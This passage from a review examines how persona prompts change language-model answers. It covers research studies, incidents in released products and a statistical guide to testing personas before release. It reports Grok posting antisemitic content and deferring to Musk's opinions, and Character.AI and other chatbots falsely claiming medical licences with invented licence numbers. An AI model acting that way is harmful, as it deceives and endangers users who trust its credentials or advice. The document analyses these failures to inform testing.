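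In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models drifted back towards their ordinary behaviour, and did so faster when users asked for practical help than when they interviewed the character. Models with a persona initially followed general instructions less well than those without, but gradually caught up in the interviews. A test of the first reply may therefore overstate a persona's effect later in a conversation. The study didn't track accuracy on factual questions, so it is unclear whether a persona's effect on accuracy also fades.

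The default assistant can drift too. In a typical test in *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) interrupted a long coding session to ask for the model's favourite programming language. In a fresh chat, models tended to reply that they have no preferences, but after real coding work they often named a language. Of 23 models, 17 moved noticeably away from the usual assistant manner, often by the first point measured. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models near the assistant, but they measured activations in short simulated chats, while Ding and colleagues judged replies to personal questions after real sessions, some with thousands of steps.

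### Steering for better answers

Few studies connect what happens inside a model to whether its answers are correct. In *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared 1,000 questions with and without a role prompt and picked the 15 features that the role increased most. They then added these features to the model's activations without the role prompt. The role was a maths teacher for arithmetic and a quiz contestant for general knowledge.

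Steering beat the plain prompt in 25 of 27 combinations of model, test and number of worked examples, and tied in the other two. It beat the role prompt in 17. The role prompt beat the plain prompt in only 12, even though Wang and colleagues used the best of five wordings each time.

| Model and test | Examples | Plain prompt | Role prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 0 | 31.9% | 27.3% | 39.8% |
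| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 4 | 72.2% | 73.7% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, simple word problems | 0 | 37.5% | 75.3% | 45.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, simple word problems | 4 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 81.3% |

The large gains from steering came when the model had no examples to follow. With four examples, the gains mostly shrank to less than a point. The baselines without examples look too low, since Gemma could solve four in five of the word problems when it saw examples and so probably already had the ability. Answers stopped after 150 tokens, so a model that started with a long introduction could have run out of room. Steering may have made it start solving the problem sooner.

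Wang and colleagues see an explanation in the features, which relate to ideas such as "math", "tutoring" and "quiz". But they averaged activations over the whole input, including the role prompt, so a feature for "quiz" may have ranked highly simply because the prompt described a quiz. The better evidence is that lower-ranked features helped less. Removing the top five and using the next best turned Llama's 7.9-point gain in general knowledge into a 1.2-point loss.

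The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier study, in which strengthening directions for roles such as chemist and doctor improved performance in those fields and some others. Strengthening such directions can evidently raise scores, at least in small models.

### Whether the model understands the role

Zhuang, Tang and colleagues proposed in *Cognitive Enhancement* (September 2026) that a role helps only if the model correctly understands both the persona and its field. They tested subject-expert personas on MMLU and on MMLU-Redux, a subset with corrected errors.

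| Model | MMLU-Redux, no role → role | MMLU, no role → role |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% → 75.4% | 75.6% → 75.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.4% → 76.7% | 78.2% → 78.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.8% → 81.0% | 82.2% → 82.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4% → 85.2% | 84.1% → 85.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.9% → 52.4% | 61.1% → 61.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.8% → 46.7% | 58.8% → 58.9% |

The gain grew with size among the Qwen3 models but never reached two points. No subject benefited in every model. The language of the role prompt mattered about as much as whether there was one, and Qwen did worst when the prompt was in Chinese, one of its main training languages.

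Zhuang and colleagues wrote fuller descriptions of the expert for seven subjects in which the role had lowered Qwen3-4B's performance. In college physics, a 7% loss shrank to 4% with a moderate description and disappeared with a rich one. In human ageing, a 4% loss disappeared with the moderate description but was 3% with the rich one. Because they picked subjects with poor results, some improvement was likely by chance.

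Zhuang and colleagues found that, in the later layers, a role changed the 4B and 8B models' uncertainty about the next token erratically but barely changed the 14B model's. In the 8B model, activations shifted a lot in the subjects whose scores rose and fell the most, and hardly at all in one whose score stayed the same. The activation comparison used three subjects chosen for their results. They say their evidence is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

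The researchers' own remedy suggests another explanation. Repeating the role prompt in eight languages raised Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Redux score from 76.7% to 82.2%, which they attribute to a better grasp of the role. But repeating it in only the best-performing language they tried raised the score to 81.9%. Repetition adds no information about the expert, so most of this gain probably has little to do with understanding the role. On MMLU, repetition in one language produced about half the gain seen with eight.

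### Tracing a changed answer

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, investigated where in a model a persona changes the answer. They gave small models prompts that differed by a single word, such as "good student" and "bad student", and selected MMLU questions that a model got right under one identity and wrong under the other. They then reran the prompt that had led to the wrong answer, replaced one component's output with its output from the prompt that had led to the right answer, and checked whether the model shifted toward the correct option.

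In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the output of early layers that process each token separately had a large effect, as did replacing the output of attention layers in the middle of the model. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers give the identity word a richer meaning, which later layers use. The experiment's design explains part of this result, because all the differences between the two runs start at that word.

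Of these studies, this one comes closest to tracing the cause of an answer flip, but the effects were tiny. On average, negative descriptions of the student lowered the probability of the correct answer by about a quarter of a percentage point compared with positive ones. A change that small flips an answer only when two options are nearly tied. The models also didn't write out their reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether a persona introduces a mistake into a chain of reasoning.

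### Four explanations for changed reasoning

| Explanation | What it predicts | A test that could separate it |
|---|---|---|
| The model imitates what such a person would write | Mistakes match what that person would get wrong | Assign a role with one known misconception and count that mistake separately |
| Following instructions competes with recalling facts | Other instructions of similar length do similar harm, mainly to recall | Replace the persona with a formatting rule, or supply the facts in the prompt |
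| Extra text prompts longer working | Unrelated text helps too, if the model can write out steps | Use neutral text of equal length, then fix the length of the working |
| The model has learned stereotypes | Accuracy depends on the group named, in subjects that fit the stereotype | Change only the name of the group |

Imitation explains a persona's voice better than its mistakes. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes a game character who knows no Spanish but overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. The model uses this information when it replies in character, and its reply changes when the object and place are changed. A model that can't keep to a stated limit is unlikely to reproduce an imagined person's ignorance of algebra accurately. Imitation may still explain some refusals, which need only a general idea of what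 the person wouldn't know.

Hu and colleagues found larger losses with longer personas, which fits their idea that instruction following competes with recall. But the added length alone could also explain the larger losses.

Hu and colleagues also provide some of the evidence that personas affect scores by making the model's working longer. In two small models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, every persona raised scores in reasoning, coding and science, and a matching expert did no better than a random one. They attribute the gain to the added length of the prompt, but they compared personas only with each other and with no persona. Testing this explanation still requires a page of neutral text as a control. Longer working also can't explain changes on tests where the model only picks a letter.

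Stereotypes are the most natural explanation when a model cites a disability or religion as its reason for abstaining, but they are harder to establish as the cause of wrong answers. By changing only one word, Poonia and Jain ruled out length as a cause, but they found no clear stereotypical pattern for race. Stereotypes also overlap with imitation, since models learn partly from prejudiced text what a person from a given group would write. Comparing the model's mistakes with those of real people from the group would help separate the two.

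Each of these explanations could be right for different models and tasks, so a single experiment should test the conditions in combination. It would ask the same questions with an expert persona, an unrelated persona, a plain instruction and neutral text, all of equal length. Half the questions could supply the necessary facts, and the model could answer with and without writing out its reasoning.

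Researchers could then build a direction from cases where the persona causes mistakes. If that direction is responsible, adding it without the persona should produce the same mistakes, and removing it with the persona in place should restore the right answers. A random direction and one that changes only the style should do neither. No study above included this full test. If a model given the French vector answers in French and gets a sum wrong, the French didn't necessarily cause the error. Similarly, showing that a direction makes a model sound like a lawyer doesn't show that it causes the model's errors.

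## Incidents in released products

A company may change a product's prompt, software and model in the same week, whereas a controlled experiment changes one thing at a time. An incident can therefore show that a failure happens in real use without showing whether the cause was the persona text, another change to the prompt or code, or the model's training.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies in public when users of the social network X tag it in a post. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X* (Czopek, 2025) recounts that on 8 July 2025 Grok made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and praised Hitler. It also recommended measures like those of the Holocaust and embraced a nickname that included Hitler's name.

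xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub since May. The table combines the edits that Neumann and colleagues found there with press reports and a statement from xAI.

| July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 or 7 | xAI adds lines to the public prompt telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated |
| 7, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | A code update starts adding old instructions to the prompt |
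| 8, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI turns the bot off |
| 9 | xAI deletes the line about politically incorrect claims |
| 12 | xAI adds a milder version of that line |
| 15 | xAI deletes a line about dry humour and vulgarity, and adds one against relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok |

xAI blamed the old instructions that the code update had added, although the line about politically incorrect claims seemed the more obvious cause. One of the old instructions gave the bot an identity, "maximally based and truth seeking AI" ("based" is slang for unafraid to hold unpopular opinions). Others covered scepticism towards the media, jokes and formatting.

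xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes. It blamed three lines. One told the bot to be blunt and not to fear offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and another to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led the bot to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce opinions already present in a thread, including hate speech.

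The identity sentence isn't on that list, although being blunt and sounding human are also part of a persona. The instruction about tone may have done the most damage, because a bot that copies the tone of a hateful thread will be hateful, which effectively lets users write part of the persona.

This explanation is plausible, but xAI didn't publish the results of its experiments, so outsiders can't tell whether one of the three lines would have been enough by itself. The line about politically incorrect claims was also in the public prompt at the time, and it may have contributed even if removing the other lines stopped the behaviour.

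The public record is incomplete too. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about being blunt doesn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company updated by hand. That fits xAI's claim that code added the line separately. Anyone who studied only the published prompt that week would therefore have missed the text xAI later blamed.

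xAI says the faulty update didn't involve the underlying language model or affect other services that used the model. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the private version of Grok seemed to behave normally, which supports xAI's account. Writing before xAI gave its explanation, he doubted that the line about politically incorrect claims could have caused the posts by itself. He was confident that it would have had no such effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and he suspected that xAI had also trained the model further.

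Even if the model didn't change that week, its earlier training could have made it unusually sensitive to such instructions. Experts told Czopek that Grok's training material, which includes posts from X, probably contributed. Someone could test this by giving several companies' models the full set of added instructions and the same threads.

xAI deleted the added instructions and rebuilt the system around them. It then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the replies to check that the problem was gone, and added monitoring and new checks before release.

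### Other Grok incidents

Neumann and colleagues write that xAI attributed the July posts to "unauthorized changes", but xAI gave that explanation for a different incident in May. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals or taxes. According to The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, xAI said that someone had modified the system prompt without authorisation in the early hours of 14 May. The modification was an instruction to give a particular response on a political topic. The May incident is evidence that a prompt can change a product's behaviour, but it is little evidence about personas, because the instruction concerned a topic rather than a character.

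In mid-July, just after xAI released Grok 4, another problem arose that had more to do with identity. According to a company statement quoted in Willison (2025), Grok 4 gave bad results when users asked for its surname because it had none, searched the web and found a viral meme about the Hitler nickname. When users asked what it thought, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that.

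Grok 4's system prompt asked for sources representing all sides of a contentious topic but didn't tell the model to consult Musk. The Decoder reports that the model looked up Musk's opinions when asked controversial questions but not when asked about the best type of mango. Willison's explanation was that the model "knows" that xAI developed it and that Musk owns xAI. If so, the model's identity affected which evidence it looked up. On 15 July, xAI added a line telling the model to rely on independent analysis instead.

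### Chatbots that claim a medical licence

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes a conversation between a state investigator and a character called Emilie, whose description on the site was "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

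The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication would help, it replied that this was within its remit as a doctor. It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to be registered in the UK. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to have a licence there too and gave an invalid number.

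Pennsylvania accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. State law lets it seek a court order without showing that anyone was harmed. Governor Shapiro's administration asked for a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continued. There appears to be no published ruling yet, so the state's claims remain allegations. The case could raise the question of whether an AI can practise medicine at all (Associated Press, 2026).

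Emilie's public description calls the character a doctor but doesn't mention a licence. The model probably made up the licence and medical school to keep the character consistent. Ji and colleagues saw something similar when a "medical researcher" persona invented a journal article and a doctor's signature. But Emilie's creator may have written a longer definition that included some of these details. The complaint doesn't reproduce such a definition or compare the character with the same model without a role.

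The persona may not be the only cause. Training for role play could make a model less likely to break character. Either the company's software did not check replies for false licence claims, or the check failed.

The problem isn't confined to one company. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, describes a test of ten popular companion and role-play chatbots by the news organisation Spotlight PA. A reporter chose a ready-made doctor character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create one, then listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. The test doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, since most users probably never ask for a licence number.

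### Laws on AI and health-care licences

Pennsylvania is relying on a general law about practising medicine, but California has a law written for AI, *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. California had already banned unlicensed people from using certain titles and phrases that imply they have a health-care licence. The new law lets the state enforce those bans against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its "advertising or functionality". It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use counts as a separate violation.

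A chatbot's replies are probably part of its functionality, so a claim like Emilie's could break the law even if the developer never wrote it. A persona prompt such as "You are a licensed psychologist" makes such claims more likely. Telling the model to analyse symptoms the way a cardiologist would is less risky if the product never presents itself to users as a doctor, though that depends on how regulators and courts read the law. Even accurate advice can violate these bans, because they concern who appears to be giving it.

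The California Board of Psychology's guidance refers to people and organisations that the board regulates. The law itself is broader. It names developers and deployers, so the state doesn't have to argue that the software is practising medicine.

Other states restrict AI therapy services as well as the title "therapist". *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. In those states, deleting the word from a prompt probably wouldn't make the service legal.

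### How a "Nerdy" personality spread

Companies also train models to play particular personas, and the effects can spread beyond those personas. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

Most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. Its system prompt instructed the model to act as a playful, wise mentor and use language that undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality.

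The prompt only partly explained this, because goblins don't appear in the part of it that OpenAI quotes. OpenAI had also trained its models to follow the personality by rewarding answers that fit it. In 76.2% of the datasets researchers checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without it. OpenAI thinks some of the model's answers were then used as examples in later training, which reinforced the habit. In the training examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

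OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality yet mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

The persona prompt explains much of the original concentration of goblins, but it can't directly explain goblins in a model that never offered the persona, so training is the best explanation for the spread. Retraining the same model without the reward would have been a stronger test, but OpenAI didn't report doing this.

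A few mentions of goblins do little harm, and OpenAI's account doesn't show that reasoning errors spread in the same way. But it points to a weakness in tests that compare a model with and without a persona. If persona training has already changed the model's default answers, the baseline includes part of the effect, and the two sets of answers could look similar even though both have changed.

### Failure rates and second-hand accounts

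OpenAI could calculate how often goblins appeared because it had data on ChatGPT's responses. Outsiders usually see only the failures that someone noticed and shared. In July 2025, some X users were trying to get offensive replies from Grok, and they had little reason to post the attempts that failed. Mowshowitz acknowledges that his examples are selected. He also warns that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything that led to a reply.

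Nobody can calculate a failure rate from screenshots without knowing the total number of replies. The total of 45,500 interactions with Emilie doesn't help much, because it doesn't include how many users asked about a licence or believed the answer. Even a rare failure can matter if it leads someone to follow bad medical advice, but a developer needs the rate to judge whether a fix has worked.

Summaries of incidents can also get the cause wrong. The OECD's incident database entry *AI Chatbots Falsely Pose as Licensed Doctors in Pennsylvania* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that attributes Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character.AI to the false claims on Talkie, Replika and the other three sites. In fact, Spotlight PA tested those sites after the lawsuit, using the state's investigation as a model.

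Rerunning old prompts can give better evidence about causes. According to The Decoder, the *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok using system prompts from different dates. One was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok said it couldn't answer without neutral statistics when given the 16 May prompt, but made a definite claim when given the July one. The newspaper concluded that xAI had pushed Grok's answers to the right.

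If the underlying model stayed the same, a test based on the published prompts is much better evidence about them than screenshots from different months. But it can't explain what Grok posted on 8 July, because the published prompts lacked the instructions that the faulty update had added.

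## What to test before relying on a persona prompt

Running the same requests with and without a persona before release is the best way to find out what it does in a product. Results from other models are a poor substitute. For example, expert roles raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on one benchmark but not its successor's. A small team can run its own test with a few hundred to a few thousand questions, a spreadsheet and some manual review.

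### Start with the purpose

Suppose a tax app has an assistant named Maya, a warm and experienced adviser. If the company wants Maya to put nervous users at ease, users have to like her manner, but accuracy only has to hold steady. If the company expects the word "adviser" to improve the calculations, the persona has to produce more accurate results than a plain request for careful calculations. Maya could easily pass one test and fail the other. The team should therefore write down the purpose and the pass mark before seeing any results, for example "users prefer the tone, and accuracy falls by no more than 2 points".

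People should judge the tone, because model judges tend to favour long and authoritative answers. They shouldn't know which prompt produced which answer. To test accuracy, the team should use questions from real requests where possible and agree on the correct answers in advance. The questions shouldn't be too easy, since a persona has almost no room to help a model that already gets 99% right.

### The prompts to compare

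Every prompt in the test starts with the same text, such as "Answer the user's question about income tax", plus any rules on safety and format. The prompts differ only in the sentence added after this text.

| Prompt | Added sentence | What a comparison with the intended persona tests |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | None | Whether the persona changes anything |
| Task instructions | State the tax year, show each step of the calculation and mention missing facts. | Whether asking directly works as well |
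| Intended persona | You are Maya, a warm tax adviser with twenty years of experience helping families. | |
| Unrelated persona | You are Maya, a warm landscape gardener with twenty years of experience helping families. | Whether the profession matters |
| Changed detail | You are Michael, a warm tax adviser with twenty years of experience helping families. | Whether an irrelevant detail matters |

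All the added sentences have 14 words, because extra text can change answers regardless of its content. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tool-calling tasks with runs that used reworded prompts with the same meaning. Rewording caused more variation than repetition. A team with the resources should therefore write two or three versions of each sentence, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing.

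The model version, temperature and tools must also stay the same, and the persona should go where the product will put it. Hu and colleagues found that moving a persona between the system prompt and the user's message mattered for Llama but made very little difference for Qwen and Mixtral. If the product opens with a scripted exchange in which the model accepts its role, the other prompts need a similar exchange.

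### What to measure

| Measure | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare final answers with the agreed ones |
| Answer flips | Count the questions lost and the questions gained separately |
| Abstentions | Count them apart from wrong answers, and read a sample for refusals that software missed |
| Explicit constraints | Have software check length, format and forbidden words |
| Unsupported details | Count names, figures and citations that don't appear in the supplied material |
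| Contrary evidence | Present the same data twice, with the labels swapped |
| Tool use | Compare the chosen tool and the exact values the model sends to it |
| Late turns | Ask the same questions after 1, 10 and 30 exchanges |

Ji and colleagues counted unsupported details in their paired test, but such a count doesn't distinguish a real statistic from an invented one. A small team can check by looking up 50 of these details and recording how many are true, false or impossible to trace.

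The check on contrary evidence is for personas with a point of view. Suppose a home-energy app has a persona who loves solar power. The team writes tables comparing the savings from solar panels and heat pumps, then copies each one with the two labels swapped, so that solar wins in one version and loses in the other but the arithmetic is the same. If the model is right 90% of the time when solar wins and 70% when it loses, its average is 80%, which might match the baseline. The bias shows up only in the 20-point gap between the two scores. The team also needs to test the prompt without a persona on the same tables, because the model may already lean one way by default.

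Recording only whether a tool call succeeded can miss poorly chosen values in the call. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "tool-drift" for cases in which irrelevant personal preferences stored in an agent's memory change the values in an otherwise correct tool call. A persona could plausibly have a similar effect. For example, an AI travel agent prompted to act as a luxury concierge might pick the right hotel-search tool but set the minimum rating to five stars, though the user never mentioned ratings. The search would succeed, but the user wouldn't see the cheaper rooms.

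Testing late turns takes more care because conversations under different prompts soon diverge. One solution is to use the same fixed list of user messages with each prompt, let the model write its own replies, and insert the test questions at the same points. Role drift may weaken the persona's effect by the thirtieth exchange, but a long conversation can also affect a model without a persona, so the baseline test needs the same long conversation.

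It also helps to record the length of each answer. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) studied prompts that ask for a particular output format, such as JSON. Right answers turned wrong least often when the format barely changed the answer's length, and more than 40% of the time when it changed the length most. Their experiment didn't include personas, but checking for large changes in length is an easy way to choose which answers to read by hand.

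### A paired test with 500 questions

Suppose the model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly without a persona, which is 80%. Here are two possible results with the persona.

| | Small loss | Large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right under both prompts | 370 | 360 |
| Right without the persona, wrong with it | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong without the persona, right with it | 25 | 15 |
| Wrong under both prompts | 75 | 85 |
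| Accuracy with the persona | 79% | 75% |
| McNemar's statistic | 0.45 | 11.4 |

In both cases 55 answers flipped, or 11% of the total. If the persona made no difference to accuracy overall, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. McNemar's test measures how surprising the actual split would be if that were true. The test excludes the 445 questions with the same result under both prompts because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, they carry no information about a difference between the two conditions.

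With $b$ answers lost and $c$ gained, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used this version to compare models' answers to the same prompts in Chinese and English. The formula gives (30 − 25)² ÷ 55, or 0.45, for the small loss and (40 − 15)² ÷ 55, or 11.4, for the large one. When there is no real difference, chance produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. It would produce a value of 0.45 or more about half the time, and one of 11.4 or more less than once in a thousand times.

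Some researchers subtract 1 from the gap between $b$ and $c$ before squaring it, which makes a significant result slightly less likely. This changes the two statistics to 0.29 and 10.5 but doesn't change the conclusions. The choice of formula matters mainly near the significance threshold. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. The gap was significant at the 0.05 level under the ordinary version of the test (p = 0.049) but not under an exact version (p = 0.054).

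Pairing the questions matters more. If the team treated 80% and 75% as scores from two separate sets of 500 questions, the 5-point drop would fall just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish that the persona is harmless. For the small loss, the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 3.9 points to a gain of 1.9. If the company's limit is a drop of 2 points, this result doesn't show that Maya meets it. The team needs to test more questions to get an interval that lies entirely above −2.

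### Compare the baseline with itself

A model can answer the same question differently on two runs of the same prompt, so some of the 55 flips would have happened anyway. To find out how many, the team should run the prompt without a persona twice and count the answers that differ.

If this produces 50 flips, the 55 flips with the persona are nothing unusual. If it produces only 10, the persona has changed many answers, even if the gains and losses nearly cancel out. McNemar's test can't distinguish these cases because it only measures whether more flips go in one direction than the other. Randomness flips answers in both directions, so it rarely produces a split as uneven as 40 to 15.

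Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model pick its most probable token each time, which reduces this randomness but doesn't always remove it. In the *Noise Floor Audit*, scores from repeated runs at that setting had correlations of 0.96 to 0.997, depending on the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), models judged the same material repeatedly. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini still changed 2.8% of its verdicts and GPT-4.1 mini 7.9%, compared with 13% to 14% at temperature 1. On one of the 29 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's verdict flipped half the time. A team that uses a model to grade answers should have it grade each answer more than once.

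The test should still use the product's temperature. Agents need particular care, because a small random difference early in a task can change every later step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) cites research that found a typical standard deviation of 1.2% between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. An apparent one-point gain from a persona there may be due to chance. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that drawing a different set of repeated answers can by itself change an evaluation's conclusion.

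With several runs per question, the team can also set a stricter standard than average accuracy. Basil and colleagues scored their 25 attempts per question in several ways, from requiring a simple majority of right answers to allowing no errors. Users of a tax app usually ask a question once, so getting it right in 15 attempts out of 25 isn't good enough.

### How many questions a test needs

Kotawala gives a formula for the number of paired questions. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it comes to

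$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(f - d^2)}{d^2}$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that flip and $d$ is the change in accuracy that the team wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means the test would detect a real change of that size four times out of five. For a 2-point drop with 11% flips, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.11 − 0.0004) ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,150 questions. A 1-point drop would take about 8,600.

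The team can also start from the number of questions it has. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the smallest change that a test can reliably detect:

$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}}$$

If 11% of answers flip on a 500-question test, the smallest change the test can reliably detect is 4.2 points. In the paper's example, 35 of 200 answers flipped, so the smallest detectable change was 8.3 points. With the same number of questions, a test can detect smaller differences between prompts that seldom disagree than between prompts that often do.

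Online calculators can lead users to about half the number of test questions they need. Kotawala worked through a comparison between scores of 65% and 60% that needed 1,028 questions. Three common tools, though not faulty, made it easy to arrive at 515 by taking the number meant for two separate samples and making the usual adjustment for pairing.

Related questions also provide less information than independent ones. If the team writes ten questions about each tax return, one misread return may lead to ten wrong answers. The standard correction multiplies the required number of questions by $1 + (m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of questions per group and $r$ is the correlation between their results. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,150 questions become about 4,100. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten models on MMLU-Pro were too small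 for the benchmark to resolve. Grouping questions by subject in the calculation raised that number to six.

Few small teams have thousands of tax questions with agreed answers, but repeating questions can partly make up for this. Suppose two runs of the baseline differ on 8% of questions, so most of the 11% flips are random. If the team runs every question five times under each prompt and averages the results, it needs only about 900 questions to detect a 2-point drop. This takes 4,500 runs per prompt instead of 2,150, but running the model usually costs much less than writing and checking questions. Each question's score is then an average rather than simply right or wrong, so a paired t-test replaces McNemar's test.

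### Swapping names and identities

Maya and Michael are worth comparing in a separate test, because people don't usually expect a character's name to affect tax calculations. The team changes one detail at a time, such as the name, gender, age or nationality, and includes a version that says only "a tax adviser". The team compares accuracy, how often the persona refuses and how cautious its advice is, since any of these may change with the name.

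Larger models need this check too. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size and its robustness to irrelevant names and favourite colours in the persona. The job assigned in the persona may also affect an agent's performance. In household tasks, Cao and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini did worst as a labourer, while Qwen3-235B did best as a student. Their test was small, so these rankings may not replicate, but a company can easily run a larger test on its own tasks.

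The main danger is a false alarm. If a team compares 12 names with the baseline at the 5% level, and none has a real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is about 46% when the comparisons are independent. In the Holm method, a simple correction, the team sorts the 12 p-values from smallest to largest. It then compares the smallest with 5% ÷ 12, the next with 5% ÷ 11 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Alternatively, the team can find the worst name on half the questions and check it on the other half.

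The same problem arises when the team compares the five main prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends fitting one statistical model to all the conditions at once that accounts for some questions being harder than others. Testing each of the five comparisons at the 1% level is simpler and more cautious, but it raises the number of questions needed from 2,150 to about 3,200.

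If a name turns out to matter, the safest fix is to leave it out of the text the model reads and show it only in the app's interface. Picking the highest-scoring name is less safe because its lead is mostly due to luck.

### Task instructions in place of a title

The simplest remedy is to replace the persona's title with a description of what a good answer should contain. For example, "experienced tax adviser" might become an instruction to state the tax year, show the working and ask about missing income. This takes no extra runs of the model, and the team can check whether each answer follows the instruction. However, somebody has to know what a good answer looks like.

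Basil and colleagues recommend task-specific instructions, but they tested only personas. *Scientific Agents* compared detailed professional profiles with a general guide to careful work, and the profiles scored slightly lower. Nobody seems to have compared a persona with equally long instructions on open-ended requests from real users. The team's own test makes that comparison for its product by including a task-instructions prompt.

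Instructions work less well when they are added to fix a persona that already causes problems. Warnings against stereotyping mostly failed to fix the problems with social-identity personas, so removing the identity is more likely to work than telling the model to ignore it.

### Solving first and styling afterwards

If a product needs the character, the model can answer the question without a persona, then rewrite the answer in the character's voice in a second run. This should keep the persona from affecting the reasoning, but Oh and colleagues concede that style and reasoning are entangled in what models write, so the rewrite may change more than the voice.

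Most of the evidence for splitting the work comes from research on formatting. Lee and colleagues had models either solve a problem and format the answer in one step, or solve it freely first and reformat the answer in a second step. Across six open-weight models, the two-step method significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. In many cases it also scored higher than free-form answers, which reformatting alone can't explain. The second step may have corrected some mistakes, or the scoring software may have found the answers more easily in a fixed format.

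The method takes two runs instead of one, so it is slower and uses about twice as many tokens. Newer models may not need it, since Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format.

Other researchers have separated reasoning from formatting within a single run. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) lets the model reason freely and applies the format only once the reasoning is complete. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (Deng, Kung and Peng, 2025) gives the formatting to a separate component, which estimates how likely each possible next token is to lead to valid output. The paper reports consistent gains over ordinary prompting in mathematical reasoning and other tasks. This approach would be hard to apply to a persona, because software can check whether a bracket is missing but not whether a sentence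 fits the persona.

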